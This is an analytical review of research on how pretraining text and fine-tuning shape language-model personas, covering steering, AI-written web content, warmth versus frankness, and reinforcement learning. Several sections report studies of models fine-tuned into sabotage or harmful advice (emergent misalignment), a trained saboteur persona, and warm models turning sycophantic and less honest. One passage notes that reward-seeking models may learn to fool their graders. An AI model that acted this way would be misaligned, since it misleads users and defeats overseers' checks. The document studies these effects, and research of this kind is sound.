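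In the formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to prompts, frequency would then raise both b, the trait's prior log odds, and a, how far the log odds move for a given push. A common trait would therefore be easier to adjust in either direction. Li and colleagues tested only lowering the trait, and only on a small model. Text from 4chan also differs from ordinary web text in many ways besides toxicity. The strongest steering damaged the 4chan model's general language ability more than the clean model's, so the same setting may not have pushed both models equally. Weak steering damaged both about equally, and that comparison still shows a large gap.

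Removing text has less predictable effects. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) left one source at a time out of a mixed corpus. Removing books, 7 per cent of the data, reduced toxic output by about 6 per cent, while removing Wikipedia, only 2 per cent of the data, increased it by about 4 per cent. Removing social media hardly changed it, but social media made up little more than 1 per cent of the corpus. Evidently, measuring how much toxic text a source contains is better than relying on its reputation.

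### How much text is enough

A rare trait might take more training because the model hasn't seen enough of it to represent it at all. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for how much exposure is enough, using facts instead of traits. For relations such as country and capital city, they checked whether a single linear formula could turn the model's internal state for each country into its state for the capital, such as "France" into "Paris".

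In OLMo-7B, such a formula reliably existed once the paired words had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The figure was about 2,000 for GPT-J, a model of similar size, and about 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. Reaching that count early or late in training made no difference in the OLMo models, for which checkpoints were available.

A thousand occurrences is very few in a corpus of about two trillion tokens. If traits behaved like facts, even a trait that most people would call rare on the web could appear often enough for a model to represent it. Appearing more often than that would mostly raise the prior, which only modestly affects the number of training examples needed. This is speculative, because a trait can't be measured by counting how often a pair of words appears, and a model may need far more varied evidence to learn a trait than to learn a country's capital.

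Merullo and colleagues found that how often two words appeared together predicted the quality of the model's representation better (a correlation of 0.82) than how often either word appeared alone (0.66 and 0.59). By analogy, a model may learn more about candid assistants from a few thousand texts in which the assistant is candid than from a million texts about candid people and a million about assistants.

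### Specialist text and personality

If the mix of training text shapes a model's character, training it on more text of one kind should shift its personality. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) made 11 variants of Llama-3-8B by continuing its pretraining on a different specialist collection for each. One variant was trained on US court opinions, another on classic literature, and a third on scientific preprints and mathematics. The others used combinations of sources such as biomedical papers, company emails, programming forums and Wikipedia. Each variant was trained on 68.6 million tokens, a tiny addition to the trillions in Llama 3's original pretraining.

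The variants then answered a 1,000-item multiple-choice personality questionnaire, which gives a score from 1 to 5 on each of the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Openness dropped from 3.13 to 2.77 in the model trained on court opinions, and conscientiousness rose from 3.25 to 3.46 in the one trained on biomedical papers and Wikipedia. Extraversion fell in all 11 variants, from 3.33 to between 2.91 and 3.16.

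The scores only weakly support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that specialist text gives a model a stable personality. A model choosing at random among five options would average 3, with a standard deviation of about 1.41, and most of the results are close to that. The original model's standard deviations lie between 1.32 and 1.44. Even the uniform fall in extraversion is weak evidence, because all 11 variants are compared with a single starting score. If that score was high by chance, all the variants would appear to fall. Their average extraversion score is 3.03, almost exactly what random choice would produce.

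Wang and colleagues measured features of the training text and argue that frequent commands ("Fix the syntax error") make a model more extraverted. But the mathematical collection had by far the most commands, and the model trained on it scored 2.99 on extraversion, lower than the original model. Across the 11 variants, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.3 between commands and extraversion. The argument predicts a positive correlation, though with so few variants the negative one could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues attribute the mathematical model's score to the collection's frequent use of "we", but an explanation that adds a new feature for each exception is hard to test.

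The experiment may have used too little text or tested the model in the wrong way. A base model choosing options on a questionnaire may not be playing any character, so grading its free writing, as the EPFL team did, would be a better measure.

### Text written by chatbots

The mix of speakers on the web is changing because chatbots now write a good deal of it. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the text used in pretraining. They estimate that about 24 per cent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 32.8 per cent among English-only pages. The overall share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

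Other counts are lower. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10 per cent of English pages in July 2026, and on over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. They also sampled Common Crawl. Pew Research Center, which published the study, says they took 10,000 pages from each of 49 snapshots. Both teams used the same main detector, but Bestvater and colleagues report the share of pages it flagged, while Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English and corrected for the errors of both. The threefold gap between their results for English pages shows how much the estimate depends on that correction and on what counts as AI-written.

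He and Govindan (2026) classified whole sites instead of pages in *DeGenTWeb*. They found that machine-written prose dominated 20.9 per cent of the sites in their sample from January to July 2026, compared with 2.0 per cent in late 2022. They consider this a lower bound, because their detector misses text from the newest models.

Bestvater and colleagues found that, on pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes had roughly doubled since early 2023, from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words, and contrasts of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" had nearly tripled. A model trained on these pages will be exposed to the chatbot manner far more often than earlier models were. This should raise the prior of the existing assistant manner and make it even easier to train. If the manner's weight in the mixture of personas rose from one in 1,000 to one in four, its distance from the base model would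 fall from at most 10 bits to at most 2, and it would appear in about one in four samples instead of one in 1,000.

A developer who wanted a different manner would need more training to get it. If a terse, plain-spoken helper was once as likely as the chatbot manner and is now 250 times less likely, its log odds against the chatbot manner start at about −5.5. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5 as before, the formula for N* puts the switch at about 30 examples, where previously none were needed. As with any rare persona, this adds little work for a developer who can write the examples and more for one who uses reinforcement learning.

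The weight of one in four is only an illustration, because it is a share of web pages, not of the helpers on the web. AI text is much more common on .com pages (29.5 per cent) than on university or US government pages (about 6 per cent each), and He and Govindan found that machine-written sites sell goods and services more often than other sites do. A model may learn the chatbot's vocabulary and punctuation from sales copy without learning much about how an assistant treats a user who is wrong.

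Developers also filter web text before training on it, which can raise or lower the share of machine-written text. A detector could lower it by removing machine-written pages. But according to Wettig and colleagues, one widely used quality filter selects text that resembles a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4, which could raise it.

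## Why unusual combinations of traits cost more

Certain traits tend to appear together in text. A reviewer who insults a film's director will often insult the cast too, and a letter full of endearments rarely lists the reader's mistakes. A model that predicts text well therefore treats evidence of one trait as evidence about others. When a developer trains the Assistant to show a trait, the training may unintentionally strengthen traits that usually appear with it and weaken traits that rarely do.

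### How training on one trait changes another

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 helpers. Some are warm and others cold. Some are frank with people who are mistaken, and others let mistakes pass. These invented figures show how many helpers fall into each group:

| | Frank | Not frank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| Cold | 380 | 220 | 600 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

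Warmth and frankness are equally common, at 40 per cent each. If they were independent, 160 helpers would have both, but only 20 do.

Now a developer fine-tunes the model on warm answers to people who have made no mistake, so the examples contain no evidence about frankness. If each answer is twice as likely from a warm helper as from a cold one, each example doubles the weight of the whole "warm" row. After five examples, the Assistant is warm with a probability of about 96 per cent, and the probability that it is frank has fallen from 40 per cent to 8, even though no example showed it letting a mistake pass. With more examples, the probability that it is frank approaches 5 per cent, the share of warm helpers who are frank.

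To get both traits, the developer needs answers that warmly correct a mistake. If each of these answers is also twice as likely to come from a frank helper as from one who isn't frank, it takes six of them before the Assistant is more likely than not to be both warm and frank. If the traits were independent, two would be enough.

Six examples is still very few, as is usual for a persona the model already contains. Training takes more examples when the Assistant rarely has a chance to be frank. Suppose all the training answers are warm, but the user is mistaken in only one conversation in ten. After ten conversations, the probability of frankness is only about 10 per cent, and it takes about 50 conversations to raise it above half. A developer who stopped early would have made the Assistant less frank, even though it corrected every mistake in the training data.

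This calculation assumes that the model chooses between whole characters. If a model represented warmth and frankness as separate settings, it could change one without changing the other. Models can evidently do this with some traits. For example, a model can talk like a pirate while explaining JavaScript.

### Personas that clash with a stereotype

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) made an early measurement of how much a clash between traits matters. They call a persona incongruous if one of its traits makes another less likely in survey data, as with a political liberal who supports higher military spending. Each of their personas combined a demographic group with a stance from Pew Research Center surveys, and they chose the stances on which the groups differed most.

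Seven models wrote statements that each persona would agree with. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the assigned stance or the opposite one, and its verdicts closely matched those of human raters. The table gives the average percentage of statements that supported the assigned stance:

| Subject | Stance only | Stance with a matching group | Stance with a clashing group |
|---|---|---|---|
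| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 |

The gap between matching and clashing groups averages 9.7 percentage points. It is largest in politics, where Liu and colleagues say the parts of a persona can clash most. They suggest that models overgeneralise from the group, so a model told to play a liberal gives the usual liberal opinions even when the prompt states a different one. They didn't test this explanation, and the table only partly fits it. If models overgeneralise, a matching group should make the stance easier to produce, but it made almost no difference.

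The models followed the prompt most of the time even when the traits clashed, so stereotypes make unusual personas harder to produce but not impossible. Larger Tulu 2 models did better. In politics, their gaps were 24 and 26 points at 7 billion parameters, and 9 and 11 points at 70 billion. The two sizes of Llama 2 chat model did about equally well.

Liu and colleagues used surveys in place of text, and the two may differ. In their analysis, 44.5 per cent of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side. If people write less about their atypical opinions than their typical ones, these combinations will appear less often in a model's training text than in life.

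*Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve this problem with additional training. Models read a backstory based on a real survey respondent and predicted that person's answers to multiple-choice questions on seven topics. Given only the backstory, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were right 27 to 29 per cent of the time. Chu and colleagues then trained small added modules to move the model's internal summary of the person towards the person's real answer and away from the other options. This raised accuracy to between 38 and 41 per cent.

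On the survey task, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B without the new method left average accuracy at about 28 per cent, no better than the backstory alone. On PersonaChat, a set of mostly stereotypical personas, ordinary fine-tuning reached 99.9 per cent. This contrast is consistent with unusual personas being harder to train, but the two tasks differ in other ways, and the survey figures pool usual and unusual personas. Before training, all three models scored exactly 13.8 per cent on politics, which suggests they may have been choosing the same options whatever the backstory. Some of the gain may therefore come from getting the models to use the backstory at all.

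Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, found that personas with many attributes can also fail by becoming too alike, which they call persona collapse. They gave eight models 1,144 personas, each defined by 26 attributes such as age, country, politics and hobbies. As each persona, the models filled in a 44-item personality questionnaire, judged 131 moral scenarios and wrote short self-introductions.

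The researchers compared the simulated personas' questionnaire answers with those of 2,058 real people. The share of real people whose answers were close to those of at least one persona ranged from 6 per cent to 80 per cent across the models. Extra training in role-play lowered the share, from 47 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B to 16 per cent for a version fine-tuned on literary characters. The personas' introductions included gender 89 per cent of the time but social class only 23 per cent.

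In this collapse, the models seem to have dropped many of the assigned attributes and given generic answers rather than stereotyped ones. On the moral scenarios, a persona's politics accounted for at most 0.5 per cent of the variation in answers, far less than it would have if the models had been giving typical liberal and conservative opinions. An unusual persona can thus fail because the model substitutes a stereotype or because it drops some of the persona's details. Xiao and colleagues tested no base models, so their results can't show whether the collapse begins in pretraining. They also screened out 856 of their original 2,000 personas as incomplete or inconsistent, which may have removed some of the most unusual ones.

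### Bad conduct as evidence of a bad character

The insecure-code experiment by Betley and colleagues fits the same pattern. The model trained to sabotage code also picked up other traits that usually accompany sabotage. The general effect, in which narrow training on bad conduct makes a model behave badly elsewhere, is called emergent misalignment.

If the bad character comes from the pretraining text, a fine-tuned model should behave worst on the questions where the base model already gave bad answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, using models fine-tuned on narrow harmful datasets, such as risky financial advice. They scored the answers to 1,414 everyday questions and 320 questions from a harmfulness benchmark. On both sets, the correlation between the base model's scores and the fine-tuned model's averaged 0.30, so the base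 model's behaviour accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation between questions.

That is weak support, and forgetting would also produce a correlation. Fine-tuning may erase part of a model's earlier safety training and bring back the base model's habits, without the model inferring anything about its own character. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on human-written answers to chemistry questions, using either the highest-voted or the lowest-voted answer to each. The lowest-voted answers caused more misalignment, but even the highest-voted ones caused some. A well-liked chemistry answer is little evidence of bad character, so forgetting or something like it probably plays a part.

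The misconduct also spreads unevenly. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful answers that combined one topic (medicine, finance or sport) with one task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising). They tested each model on all twelve combinations. Misconduct carried over to new topics fairly evenly but usually weakened when the task changed. The models therefore seem to have learned a narrower trait than "the Assistant is malicious", perhaps closer to "the Assistant gives harmful advice". The requests may explain part of the pattern, since a summary leaves less room for harm than a recommendation.

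Reversing the damage was much easier. Further training on good answers from almost any one of the twelve combinations reduced misconduct to near zero on all kinds of task. In the formula for N*, the well-behaved Assistant would still have a high prior, so little evidence would bring it back. Askin and colleagues similarly suggest that earlier safety training may explain the result of a related experiment.

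The researchers trained small networks from scratch on an artificial language to find out whether the pretraining text affects the spread. Each prompt in this language is a sequence of steps, and each task has two valid answers. In the easiest task, the two answers are the last step and the first. In the hardest, they are all the steps from one hidden set and all the steps from another. The researchers labelled the second answer "misaligned", although it is also valid.

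They pretrained four networks on text in which 32.5, 55, 77.5 or 100 per cent of the examples gave the second answer. They then trained every network to give the first answer throughout. Finally, they trained each network for just eight steps to give the second answer on one task in one domain, the equivalent of a topic. They measured relative spread, which is the rate at which the network gave the second answer everywhere else, divided by the rate at which it did so on the task and domain it had just been trained on.

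As the share of second answers in pretraining rose from 32.5 to 100 per cent, relative spread rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 on the hard task but stayed between about 0.27 and 0.31 on the easy one. More exposure to second answers in pretraining therefore made a later change spread further only on the hard task, which the network had learned poorly. This happened even though training after pretraining had taught the network to give the other answer.

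This supports a link between how often something appears in text and how far later training spreads, but it doesn't show that the training spreads because the network infers a character. The pretraining examples used one answer or the other at random, so the text contained no speakers who consistently gave the second answer. The spread must therefore have come from something other than which traits occur together, perhaps from computations that different tasks share. There was also only one network for each proportion of second answers. Askin and colleagues say it is an open question whether the pattern holds in natural language.

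### Changing what an example implies

If bad conduct spreads because of what it implies about the speaker, a developer can try to change the implication. Inoculation prompting does this with training examples that include an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour. The developer leaves the instruction out when the model goes into use.

Suppose a malicious programmer leaves a security hole in 90 per cent of programs and an ordinary one does so in 5 per cent. Each insecure program then multiplies the odds of malice by 18, and four of them raise the probability of a malicious Assistant from one in 10,000 to about 91 per cent. But if the request asks for a security hole, and an ordinary programmer would also comply 90 per cent of the time, an insecure program is equally likely from both, so no number of such examples raises the probability of malice. This matches what Betley and colleagues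 found when the requests asked for insecure code.

The protection depends on how fully the instruction explains the answer. If ordinary programmers would comply only 60 per cent of the time, each example still multiplies the odds of malice by 1.5, and after 23 examples a malicious Assistant is more likely than not. A training set may contain thousands of examples, so an instruction that only partly explains the answer might delay the change without preventing it.

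In principle, the same method could protect a harmless combination such as warmth with frankness. A developer could add an instruction to the warm training examples to let small mistakes pass, so that a missed correction would not count as evidence that the Assistant isn't frank. The instruction must not also ask for warmth, because the model would then be less likely to stay warm once the instruction was removed.

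### Does training for warmth make a model less accurate?

Developers want both warmth and accuracy, and the two may clash in this way. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 1,617 real conversations between users and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to sound like a close and supportive friend, with instructions to keep the facts unchanged. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

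The warm models made more errors than the originals on all four tests, which covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average increase on ordinary questions was 7.43 points. When users stated a false belief along with the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. When users said they were sad, the gap was 11.9 points. The later journal version is titled *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, which is slightly more cautious than the preprint's title.

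Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty may be in tension in human writing, or that people reward warmth over accuracy when they rate a model's answers. The first is the co-occurrence explanation. Warm speakers often soften hard truths, and the training conversations may have included few who don't. The loss could also come from the training examples, either because rewriting them changed more than their tone or because any fine-tuning on these conversations does harm.

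As a check, the original study's researchers rewrote the same conversations in a cold style and trained two of the larger models on them. The change in errors ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so the conversations alone didn't cause the loss in those models. The researchers also asked the same two models for warmth in a system prompt, without any fine-tuning. Errors rose again, though less consistently, by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs. Because this happened without training, the effect can't depend on training examples. But both the prompt and the instructions for the warm rewrites told the model to reassure users and validate their feelings, which goes somewhat beyond tone.

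Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that fine-tuning on mismatched data is the main cause. They built a larger version of the dataset, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on the original replies as well as on warm rewrites. The original replies did about as much damage as the warm ones, and sometimes more. For example, Llama's accuracy on questions about common misconceptions fell by 9 points with either version.

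Both studies may be right. Shi and colleagues used smaller models and about ten times as many conversations, so forgetting could have had a larger effect. Neither study trained a large model on the untouched replies, which would be the most direct comparison.

Shi and colleagues also built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. One version was warm throughout. In the other, the tone depended on the subject, so that replies were firm on questions that invited flattery and warm only when users needed emotional support. Most accuracy scores now changed little. The exception was a test of honesty under pressure, which checks whether a model contradicts what it has said it believes. The table gives the percentage of honest replies:

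| Training | Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 31 | 68 |
| Original conversations | 34 | 63 | 42 |
| Original conversations, warm rewrite | 42 | 65 | 57 |
| Matched examples, all warm | 27 | 22 | 55 |
| Matched examples, tone varied by subject | 42 | 51 | 62 |

Training on the uniformly warm version of the matched examples made all three models less honest than they were before training, and less honest than training on the varied tone did. This is close to what the co-occurrence explanation predicts, because a warm speaker may know the truth and still not say it. But the original conversations gave the opposite result on the same test, with every model more honest after training on the warm rewrites than on the untouched replies. The test has only 125 questions, and Qwen's honesty doubled after training on ordinary chat, so small differences mean little. The matched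 examples also had no neutral version, and the varied tone may have done better because it included firm answers, which are direct evidence of a frank speaker.

If warmth and frankness are tied together, pushing a model towards frankness should also make it colder. *FIGS* (2026) reports something like this from tests of eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A system prompt that told the models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it also made seven of them more likely to withhold validation that the user deserved. Most of the models rarely did this without the prompt. Two of the four models tested with a version of the prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still became colder.

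The two traits move together in these results, but the cause is unclear. Nobody seems to have counted how often warm speakers in a pretraining corpus leave mistakes uncorrected, and all the models in these experiments had already been post-trained. The link could therefore come from web text, from people who preferred warm answers to accurate ones during post-training, or from both.

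## What training by example and training by reward need to start from

A developer who wants an assistant that is warm but still corrects mistakes can write answers that do both and train the model to imitate them, even if the model would never have given such answers on its own. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces, so the rarity of a trait matters much more than it does in training by example.

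Suppose a model shows some behaviour with probability p, and training adjusts the log odds of that behaviour directly. Each example to imitate raises the log odds in proportion to 1 − p, which is close to 1 when the behaviour is rare. If the model instead receives a reward of 1 for the behaviour and 0 otherwise, the average increase is proportional to p(1 − p), because the model has to produce the behaviour before it can be rewarded. For a behaviour that appears in one reply in 1,000, the average increase from reward is therefore 1,000 times smaller than the increase from imitation.

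### How often a rare behaviour turns up

In reinforcement learning, the model usually answers each prompt several times. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, compares the answers to the same prompt and makes those that scored above the group's average more likely. If no answer in the group shows the behaviour, the reward has nothing to favour. The chance that at least one of n answers shows it is

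1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 16 answers per prompt, a behaviour with probability 0.001 appears in about 1.6 per cent of groups, and one with probability 0.1 appears in about 81 per cent. GRPO also rescales the scores within each group, which gives a lone success more weight, but this doesn't help when a group has no successes.

Developers often penalise the model for moving far from where it started, because a model that pursues reward without limit may lose other abilities or learn to fool the grader. Training then tries to maximise

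average reward − β · KL(new model ‖ old model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible new model multiplies the old probability of each reply y by exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the reward for that reply, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If every reply that shows the behaviour earns Δr more than every reply that doesn't, then

new odds = old odds × exp(Δr/β)

With Δr/β = 5, the odds rise by a factor of about 148. The table shows what that does for behaviours of different rarity:

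| Starting probability | Groups of 16 that contain the behaviour | Probability at the optimum, with Δr/β = 5 | Δr/β needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 94% | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 60% | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 13% | 6.9 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0016% | 0.015% | 13.8 |

The last column grows slowly. A behaviour that is 100,000 times rarer needs only about six times the reward, or a sixth of the penalty, to reach even odds. This is because the reward adds Δr/β to the log odds whatever their starting value, much as steering does in the formula Bigelow and colleagues fitted. The main obstacle is therefore finding the behaviour in the first place.

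Real training doesn't always reach this optimum. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained small models from scratch on mathematical text that contained several styles of worked solution, some in code and some in ordinary English. They then rewarded the models for correct answers to school problems. In each mixture they tried, one style soon crowded out the others, usually the one that gave the most correct answers, even if it started out less common. In one run, a style that began at 28 per cent of the model's answers displaced one that began at 62 per cent.

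The researchers then doubled the amount of pretraining text in the style that had lost. The starting shares hardly changed and that style was still less accurate, but this time training settled on it. The formula doesn't explain this reversal, so the amount of pretraining text in a style may matter in ways that the style's starting probability doesn't capture. The penalty did have roughly the expected effect. When the researchers made it ten times stronger in another run, some answers were still in a second style after training, and overall accuracy was about the same.

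### The Countdown experiment

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used the same reinforcement learning to train two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown. In this game, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started out poor at the game. After 250 training steps with four attempts per puzzle, Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 per cent.

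The researchers looked for four habits in the models' reasoning: checking results, abandoning an approach that isn't working (backtracking), setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning. Around step 30 of that training, Qwen's answers became longer and more accurate as it checked and backtracked more. Llama showed little of either habit at any stage.

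To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display them. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or beat Qwen. It did just as well when all the example solutions were wrong, as long as they contained the habits. When the examples were instead padded to the same length with placeholder text, Llama stayed at about 30 to 35 per cent, so longer answers alone don't explain the improvement. When the examples contained all four habits, checking and backtracking grew stronger during reinforcement learning and the other two faded.

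The examples made certain habits common enough in Llama for the reward to reinforce the useful ones. They can't have taught Llama much about getting the right answer, since examples with wrong answers worked equally well.

Gandhi and colleagues also used a larger Qwen model to search for the four habits in 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text. Checking and backtracking were infrequent even in these. The researchers selected documents rich in the four habits, had the same model rewrite them as a question, a line of thought and an answer, and continued Llama's pretraining on the rewritten text. Llama then improved as much under reinforcement learning as Qwen did.

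Llama improved only a little after training on a control set of the same size, which Qwen had rewritten from documents with few of the habits. So even if the rewriting passed on some of Qwen's way of reasoning, that doesn't explain most of the gain. Each set contained 8.3 million tokens, a tiny amount by pretraining standards. At least for these habits, a developer could make up for their scarcity on the web with little extra data.

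### How much exposure reward needs

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) varied the exposure during pretraining itself. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated arithmetic problems, with settings such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Most of the text used one setting, with problems of 2 to 20 steps. A small share used a second setting, with problems of only two steps. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, with problems of up to 20 steps.

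Reinforcement learning failed to transfer the model's skills to the second setting when that setting was absent from the pretraining data or made up only 0.1 per cent of it. At 1 per cent, the skills transferred well, even to 20-step problems. The test was whether at least one of 128 attempts got both the answer and every step right.

It is hard to say what this threshold would be for a larger model, because the experiment can't show whether the share of the data matters (1 per cent) or the amount (about 100 million of 10 billion tokens). If the share matters, a trait would need 60 billion tokens in a corpus of 6 trillion, which few unusual traits could reach. If the amount matters, about 100 million tokens would be enough, which is less than 0.002 per cent of that corpus.

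The 0.1 per cent that was too little still came to about 10 million tokens, more than the 8.3 million that were enough for Llama in the Countdown study. Llama might have needed less text because it was a much larger model with far broader pretraining, or because it was trained on the extra text last, just before reinforcement learning.

In a separate experiment, Zhang, Neubig and Yue pretrained a model on problems of up to ten steps, then varied the difficulty of the problems they rewarded it for solving. Rewarding it for problems it could already solve made it more reliable on those but didn't extend what it could do. Problems of 11 to 14 steps, which it solved occasionally, worked best and also improved its results on harder ones. Problems of 17 to 20 steps, which it almost never solved, were too hard to work as well.

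Zhang, Neubig and Yue therefore advise developers to choose tasks that the model fails on the first attempt but solves at least once in many attempts. They also found that, with the same total computing budget, midtraining on problems of intermediate difficulty followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 per cent on the hardest problems. Like the extra text in the Countdown study, midtraining makes successes common enough for training by reward to work.

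### From reasoning habits to character

The sampling argument applies to character as well. If a model contradicts its users in one of every 100,000 replies, a developer who rewards disagreement will use almost all the available computing power on replies that agree. But three differences between reasoning and character affect how far the results apply to character.

In Countdown, the program rewarded only correct answers, and backtracking spread because it led to them. Candour may not help a model solve anything, so the developer has to reward it directly, using a grader that can recognise it. The effort needed to train candour therefore depends partly on how good the grader is. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* proposes adding a score for how well the model's whole chain of reasoning fits a written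 constitution.

Character also comes in degrees. A Countdown solution is either right or wrong, but a judge can give a reply a higher score for being slightly less flattering than the others in its group. Reward can then move the model towards frankness in small steps, even if it never gave a fully frank reply at the start. This only works if the intermediate steps score better than the starting point. A judge of frankness might not score a vague reply that neither agrees nor disagrees any higher than open flattery.

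A developer can often make a trait appear by asking for it. A model that almost never contradicts users may contradict them readily when a system prompt describes it as blunt.

Much of this reasoning still lacks measurements. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for describing in numbers which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers say the discussion now relies mostly on qualitative arguments.

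### Describing the character first

Developers usually get around a scarcity of examples by describing the wanted character in a prompt, collecting the model's answers, and then training the model to give similar answers without the description. If the description raises a behaviour's probability from 0.001 to 0.5, practically every group of 16 answers will contain the behaviour at least once. The developer gets plenty of examples and has to write only the description.

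Claude's character training worked in a similar way, according to a 2024 interview with Amanda Askell of Anthropic quoted in RLHF Book. Researchers wrote descriptions of traits. The model then wrote user questions relevant to each trait, answered them, and ranked its answers by how well they fitted the description. The process used no human-written answers. Anthropic later also used supervised training on a long document describing who Claude should be.

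Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published the first open version of such a method in *Open Character Training* (2025). They trained 11 personas into each of three chat models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B). The personas included a sarcastic assistant, a poetic one, a sycophantic one, a saboteur, and one called "flourishing", which tells people hard truths and puts the good of humanity first.

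For each persona, the researchers wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, was given the constitution and answered a set of prompts in character, while the small model answered the same prompts as it normally would. Direct preference optimisation then trained the small model to make the larger model's answers more likely relative to its own. Although this is a preference method, it worked much like training by example, because the small model never had to produce the trait itself.

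Once the small model was partly in character, it could supply more training material. It wrote 10,000 replies to prompts asking it to reflect on its character, and 2,000 conversations with itself. The researchers then fine-tuned it on these texts. In one of them, a Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

The researchers tested how well the models kept their new character when told to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. They used 500 prompts, each with eight versions of this instruction. A separate classifier then tried to identify which of the 11 personas the model had been given from each reply. Models given a persona only through a system prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. Steering preserved the persona well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. On average across the models,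 the trained characters were the easiest to recognise. The comparison is slightly unfair to system prompts, since a prompted model that stops acting when the user tells it to is following instructions.

In another test, the original model answered first in its ordinary voice, then the user asked to hear more and the trained model had to continue. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of a persona's replies that the classifier found with the share of its guesses for that persona that were right.

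| Training | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the larger model | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| The same, plus the self-written texts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The self-written texts clearly helped, but it is less clear why. Adding them also increased the amount of training, and Maiya and colleagues didn't compare them with an equal amount of extra material from the larger model. They say that finding the mechanism would require varying the amount, diversity and source of these texts.

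Prompted characters tend to be crude and exaggerated, but the models trained on their answers were less so, at least according to GLM 4.5 Air, which was both teacher and judge. It rated the trained Llama and Qwen models more coherent than the prompted versions in about nine comparisons out of ten. The trained Gemma won only 56.5 per cent of its comparisons, and the researchers had noticed that Gemma overacted less when prompted.

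The method also made different models more alike. Maiya and colleagues asked each model to adopt one of two traits without saying which it had chosen, then had the judge guess. They used 25,000 replies to rank about 150 traits by how often the model favoured them. The average rank correlation between the three models was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training for the "loving" persona. Training by example therefore seems to depend little on a model's initial preferences, although all three models had the same teacher.

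Maiya and colleagues report that training caused a notable loss of general ability only with the saboteur persona, whose constitution encourages misleading answers. But in their own results, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with the "flourishing" persona and to 47.4 with the "loving" one, far more than the standard error of 1.2. It is odd that training a model to tell hard truths would make it less accurate. Llama's score fell by 3 points with the same persona and Gemma's hardly changed, so the drop may come from how the training affected particular models rather than from the persona.

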